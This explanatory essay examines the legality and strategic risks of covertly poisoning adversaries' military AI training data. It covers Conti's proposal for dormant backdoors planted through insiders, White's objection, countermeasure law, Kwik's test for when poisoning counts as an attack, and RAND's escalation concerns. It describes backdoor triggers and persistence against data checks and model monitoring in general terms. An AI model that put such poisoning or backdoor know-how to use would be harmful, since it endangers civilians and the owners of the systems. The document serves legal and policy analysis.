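An owner who finds poison in a model often can't be sure of removing all of it. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, sees that durability as a reason to use data poisoning as a weapon, while Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, sees it as a reason for restraint. International law has no general ban on irreversible operations. But reversibility matters to one legal justification for poisoning in peacetime, and the legality of poisoning in wartime depends largely on what harm the poisoner could foresee.

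### Conti's case for covert poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Conti proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. Drones trained to recognise military vehicles might then misidentify American ones. Conti argues that poisoning costs little, forces the enemy to spend heavily on finding and repairing the damage, and allows Washington to deny involvement. Enemy commanders who stopped trusting their targeting software might also return to human decision-making, which Conti considers less efficient.

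Recruiting an engineer who works on the enemy's systems is the riskiest method, but Conti thinks it is the most likely to succeed. Someone with direct access to a laboratory, a contractor or a data archive could tailor the poison to its target. Conti favours gradual poisoning, in which small distortions add up, and dormant backdoors, calling the latter the ultimate goal "to ensure long-term persistence". To show that recruitment is realistic, Conti points out that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. That figure is little evidence of access to military archives in China.

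Conti's legal authority is Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve covert action in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. Conti suggests that another intelligence agency could lead while the Defense Department supplied technical help, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a precedent for this kind of cooperation. The Pentagon manual that Conti cites doesn't define specific cyber techniques, so the argument that it covers poisoning is an inference from its general rules on intelligence work. All of this is American law, which can authorise officials to act but doesn't determine whether they breach US obligations to other countries.

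### Persistence, control and knowledge

The proposal assumes that the poison will last. A dormant backdoor survives only while the enemy keeps using the poisoned model or data, so switching to a new supplier or dataset could end the operation even if no one notices the poison. Gradual poisoning requires the attacker to keep adding poison, through an insider or from outside. Conti accepts that Chinese and Russian defences, such as data checks and monitoring of deployed models, make sustained operations harder.

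The proposal also assumes that poisoners have a good deal of control over when a backdoor activates. Conti says that planners should protect civilians by designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that they can. One language-model backdoor responded equally well to file paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, and the trigger in the surveillance experiment was darkness, which isn't limited to military situations. A poisoner also can't check how narrow a trigger is without testing the enemy's model.

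Conti is more careful about effects than the post's title suggests, writing that corrupted data may "statistically increase the likelihood" of misidentification and rejecting the claim that it will "ensure misidentification". But even a statistical effect is hard to confirm from outside.

Some of the promised benefits also conflict. A hidden backdoor doesn't reduce trust in a system until the system fails visibly or its owner finds the poison. The owner can then start repairs and look for whoever was responsible. An operation might stay hidden for years before it damages trust, but it probably wouldn't last much longer after that.

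Conti's treatment of misfires has a similar problem, because a misfire that spares American forces can still do damage elsewhere. Conti counts misfires as a benefit if an enemy keeps using a poisoned system, since they make the enemy's forces less effective. Elsewhere in the post, Conti warns that a misfire could cause physical destruction, and that an enemy whose corrupted system harmed civilians might blame the United States.

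### White's objection

White responded to this debate in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (January 2026), comparing poisoned data with contaminated fuel for an armoured vehicle. The fuel damages the vehicle and has little effect on civilians. But organisations mix, reuse and share datasets, so poison aimed at a targeting system might also reach civilian infrastructure or humanitarian systems.

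Military and civilian users share some of these systems. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, the software that helps commanders make decisions relies partly on commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of the Maven targeting system. Homeland Security News Wire warns that a state trying only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses and civilian harm. Neither source gives an example of poisoning that spread from a military target to a civilian one.

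How far poison spreads probably depends on where it enters. Few civilians would train a model on a ministry's guarded archive of tank photographs, but any developer might collect a poisoned web page. Conti's insider would therefore put fewer civilians at risk than an attacker who published poison on the open web, though the insider is much harder to recruit.

An owner with a complete list of the poisoned samples and enough clean data can remove the poison by retraining from scratch, so White's description of poison as "often impossible to fully remediate" is too strong in that case. It is more accurate when the list is incomplete, or when a ministry depends on a commercial model that it can't retrain.

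Sharing makes complete removal much less likely. Suppose that 20 organisations have trained models on a poisoned dataset, and that each has a 90% chance of hearing about the problem and repairing its model. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Each owner's model may be repairable, but there is still an 88% chance that at least one poisoned model remains in use.

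### The gap before a war

White's main legal concern is that a state would usually plant poison in peacetime, while international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) generally applies only once an armed conflict exists. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. If the poisoned system kills someone in a later war, the law governs how its owner used it then, but not the earlier poisoning. Human rights law may cover some cases, but White notes that it has limited reach outside a state's own territory.

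*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) reports that 159 states voted in December 2024 for a UN resolution affirming that international law applies at every stage of the life cycle of military AI, and two voted against. But the resolution says that the law applies to "matters governed by it", so it doesn't seem to close this gap by extending wartime rules to peacetime acts.

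White turns instead to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Under the clause, principles drawn from established custom, humanity and the public conscience still protect people in cases the treaties don't cover. White would ask whether the poisoner could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected systems are, and whether anyone could reverse or control the effects. Poisoning a hospital's data would be hard to justify by these tests, even if no war had begun.

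White acknowledges the orthodox view that the clause belongs to the law of war and therefore has the same gap. One possible reply is that the clause exists to prevent legal vacuums and should apply more widely. White adds that even if lawyers reject this, the argument exposes the weakness of a system in which whole bodies of law start or stop applying depending on whether a war has begun.

Similar language appears in peacetime law. In 1934 the Institut de droit international, a learned society, said that states taking countermeasures must avoid harsh measures contrary to "the laws of humanity or the demands of the public conscience". This supports White's view that such limits needn't depend on war. But the resolution was written by scholars and covers only one kind of peacetime act, and White concedes that the Martens Clause would supply no precise rules. For now, a government could reject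 White's argument for restraint without clearly breaking the law.

### Is sabotaging data unlawful?

The American law professors Corn and Jensen (2023) had already asked, in *“Attacking” Big Data*, whether in peacetime the United States could lawfully corrupt the datasets behind China's AI research. In a summary for Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, so its legality depends on its effects and purpose.

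The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, except with the affected state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other over matters that international law leaves each state to decide. Whether it does depends on the intended outcome. Corrupting data to dictate a policy to China might be coercion, but doing so to slow a research project might not be.

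They conclude that "carefully crafted precision tools" might impede China's progress without breaking international law, though they say they aren't advocating this. Precision matters because a state may intend to affect only one laboratory and end up corrupting a dataset that many others use. States also disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty without coercing anyone. If it can, some of these operations would be unlawful.

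### What Article 49(3) requires

If poisoning does breach an obligation, the state responsible might defend it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own unlawful act or provide reparation for it. The rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but tribunals often treat them as evidence of customary law. Article 49(3) says that countermeasures must, "as far as possible", allow the state taking them to resume performing the obligation it has suspended.

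The clearest example of a reversible countermeasure is a freeze on another state's assets, which a government can lift once the dispute ends. *Countermeasures*, which reprints the Commission's commentary alongside later decisions, explains that a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it resume its obligations. The duty isn't absolute, because some effects can't be reversed. But irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and states may not use countermeasures to punish.

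In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a countermeasure must be reversible because its purpose is to induce compliance. The court didn't decide whether the diversion of the river met that condition, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate.

Several other conditions would cause trouble for a covert poisoner:

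- The target must have committed an unlawful act against the state that responds. A state that wrongly believes this acts at its own risk. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research usually isn't such an act, so countermeasures would mostly be unavailable against it.
- The injured state must first demand that the target comply, and must offer to negotiate. It could do this without mentioning the poison, but a backdoor that the target doesn't know about puts no pressure on it.
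- The measure can't excuse a breach of obligations to a third state. It may indirectly harm that state's interests, as when a trade suspension costs foreign companies business. If poison spread to a neutral country's systems and violated its rights, the poisoner would have no defence against that country.
- The measure can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

### Untriggered backdoors and lists of poisoned samples

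Suppose State A has grounds for a countermeasure and plants a backdoor in State B's vehicle detector. B then complies with A's demands, and A stops using the trigger. Whether this satisfies Article 49(3) depends on which obligation A had suspended. If A's only breach was making the detector fail, A has resumed performing its obligation. If planting the backdoor was itself a continuing breach, withholding the trigger isn't enough, because the backdoor is still in the detector's weights.

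The stricter reading seems to fit the commentary better. The commentary says that countermeasures shouldn't create situations that nobody can rectify, whatever the target does, and B can't remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

A has a better claim to reversibility if it hands over a complete list of the poisoned samples. B could then remove them and retrain. But A might have lost track of some samples, and B has reason to doubt any list from the state that poisoned its data. B can inspect the listed images for a common pattern, but this won't show whether A left out any poisoned ones. A dishonest list could also include clean images so that B deletes them.

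Even a truthful list doesn't help B much if B lacks the original data or the resources to retrain. Other organisations may also have copied the samples, and the list can't reverse harm the detector has already caused. But Article 49(3) requires A only to make resumption possible as far as it can. A state that recorded every sample and disclosed the list promptly would be in a much stronger position than one that inserted poisoned samples without keeping records. By disclosing the list, however, A would lose its deniability, which is one of the main attractions of Conti's proposal.

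Continuous injection into a detector that learns from live data may be easier to justify on this point, because A can stop injecting and let clean data correct the error, if the detector still accepts it. A state would find it hard to justify poisoning if it could achieve the same result by freezing assets.

### When poisoning counts as an attack

Once a war has begun, the poisoner's legal duties depend partly on whether the poisoning counts as an "attack". Article 49(1) of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence. (This is a different Article 49 from the one on countermeasures.) Changing a label isn't violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly look at the consequences, so poisoning can be an attack if it leads to death, injury or physical damage. An attacker has to check that its targets are military, take precautions and weigh the expected civilian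 harm against the military advantage. If the poisoning isn't an attack, the poisoner still has to take constant care to spare civilians but doesn't have to weigh the harm to them against the military advantage.

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. The result depends on what the poisoner intended, knew or strongly suspected would happen. The table gives the results for different aims.

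| What the poisoner wants the system to do | Is it an attack under Kwik's test? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste shots on anything except the poisoner's forces | Yes, if death, injury or damage is foreseeable |
| Overlook the poisoner's forces | Probably not, unless lost military capability counts as harm |
| Make more errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

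Kwik thinks that poisoning is generally less likely than other methods of deceiving AI to count as an attack, because the system may not be used until much later. If a poisoner makes a weapon fire too readily, but its owner won't deploy it until the following month, the poisoner can hardly estimate the civilian harm. Backdoors are the most likely to qualify, because the attacker can choose when and where to trigger them. This control makes a backdoor look reversible, but it also makes the attacker more responsible for the results.

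This test is stricter on poisoners than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict. Under the manual, an intruder who intends to make a weapon fire indiscriminately takes on an attacker's duties, but one who only foresees this does not. Kwik would impose those duties on both. Even a careful owner may be unable to detect the interference in time, and civilians would lose protection if neither side had to consider them.

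Lawyers also disagree about whether loss of function is enough to make an operation an attack. On the narrow view, stopping a detector from recognising tanks isn't an attack, because nobody has been hurt and the hardware still works. On a broader view, serious damage to a military capability can count even without physical destruction. Conti's example of drones that misidentify American vehicles may or may not count as an attack, depending on the view taken. Kwik points out that the choice of view makes little practical difference when the only effect is that a weapon fires less, since this adds little risk to civilians.

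US military doctrine adds to the confusion by using "attack" for disruption and manipulation as well as destruction, as Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) explain in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*. A 2023 Army publication tells forces to "attack threat data, information, and networks", but an order to "attack" data doesn't show that the operation meets the legal definition of an attack. Bobenrieth and Watts want clearer official guidance, partly because they expect less specialised lawyers to advise on more of these operations.

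Poisoning a model so that it labels soldiers as civilians or Red Cross workers may raise the separate problem of perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status. Kwik leans towards the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, so fooling a model alone wouldn't qualify. The case for calling it perfidy is stronger if the false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike.

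### A poisoned detector fires on civilians

Suppose that two years before a war, State A slips pictures of vehicles under orange tarpaulins, all labelled "tank", into the archive that State B uses to train its drones. State A plans to put similar tarpaulins over decoys so that the drones waste missiles. When the war starts, the plan works, but a drone also fires on a farm lorry with an orange tarpaulin and kills the driver.

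A planted the poison in peacetime, so the wartime rules on attacks didn't apply to that act. Setting out the decoys is different because A does it during the war and chooses where they go. Decoys in an empty field seem to be an ordinary ruse, which the law permits. If A puts them next to a busy market, civilian deaths are foreseeable, and under Kwik's test A has to take on an attacker's duties.

The lorry is harder to deal with because A did nothing that day. Suppose that B's drones see 2,000 civilian lorries a month and 1% of them have orange tarpaulins. The detector reports half of these as tanks, and B's operators fire on a fifth of the reports. The expected number of strikes on civilian lorries is

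2,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 a month

If A had these figures, it could foresee the deaths. But its only act that led to the strike on the lorry took place before the war, in the gap that White describes. If A instead used continuous injection and kept adding poisoned pictures after the war began, each delivery would be a wartime act, and a court could ask what harm A foresaw at that point.

A probably wouldn't have such precise figures. Poisoners have an incentive to learn less about the enemy's system, because ignorance makes it easier to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Kwik's test limits this excuse because it covers recklessness and counts the design of the poison as evidence of intent. A trigger as common as an orange tarpaulin would suggest that A accepted a risk to civilians.

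B also has to test its drones, monitor them and intervene when they behave dangerously, even if A broke the law. Kwik limits these duties to interference that B could foresee and identify, so B may not be at fault for the strike on the first lorry. If B investigated that strike, saw the pattern and kept flying the same drones, the next strike would be much harder to excuse.

B is also probably the only party that can work out what happened, because it has the model and the drone's records. It has an obvious reason to blame A, which has its own obvious reason to deny involvement.

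### Escalation, attribution and trust

Uncertainty of this kind is a central concern of *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office. The researchers analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in military systems or critical infrastructure. Their summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, warns that governments may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. They also may not know who carried out an attack, especially as the necessary technology becomes available to non-state groups.

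A simple calculation shows how easily a government could accuse the wrong party. Suppose that poisoning causes 2% of serious failures, and that investigators correctly classify 90% of poisoned systems and 90% of the others. When they report poisoning, the chance that they are right is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

About five out of six such findings would be false alarms. In a crisis, a government might act on one before anyone had time to check it.

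Conti wants enemy commanders to lose trust in their systems, hesitate and make mistakes, but RAND treats mistrust and miscalculation as dangers to both sides, since a confused opponent may overreact as well as hesitate. RAND also finds that the mere perception that British systems are vulnerable could weaken Britain's credibility with its allies and adversaries. Even a false rumour of poisoning might therefore do some of the damage of a real attack.

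The most serious danger is that an attacker could accidentally interfere with nuclear command. Some communication and control systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to disrupt only conventional operations could affect both. The other side might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. RAND's scenarios include such paths to escalation but can't show how likely they are.

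The Atlantic Council is somewhat less worried about AI itself. In a study for NATO, it concludes that escalation will depend on effects on the ground, such as casualties and the choice of target, rather than on whether a system uses AI. The Council agrees that the speed and opacity of these systems leave more room for misunderstanding. In the tarpaulin case, B would probably respond to the driver's death in much the same way whatever software the drone used, but it might blame A for its own detector's mistake.

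RAND recommends fallback systems, investigations after serious incidents, and agreed channels for rivals to discuss those incidents. A state could use such a channel to hand over a list of poisoned samples before a faulty detector started a wider conflict, but it would have to admit to the poisoning.
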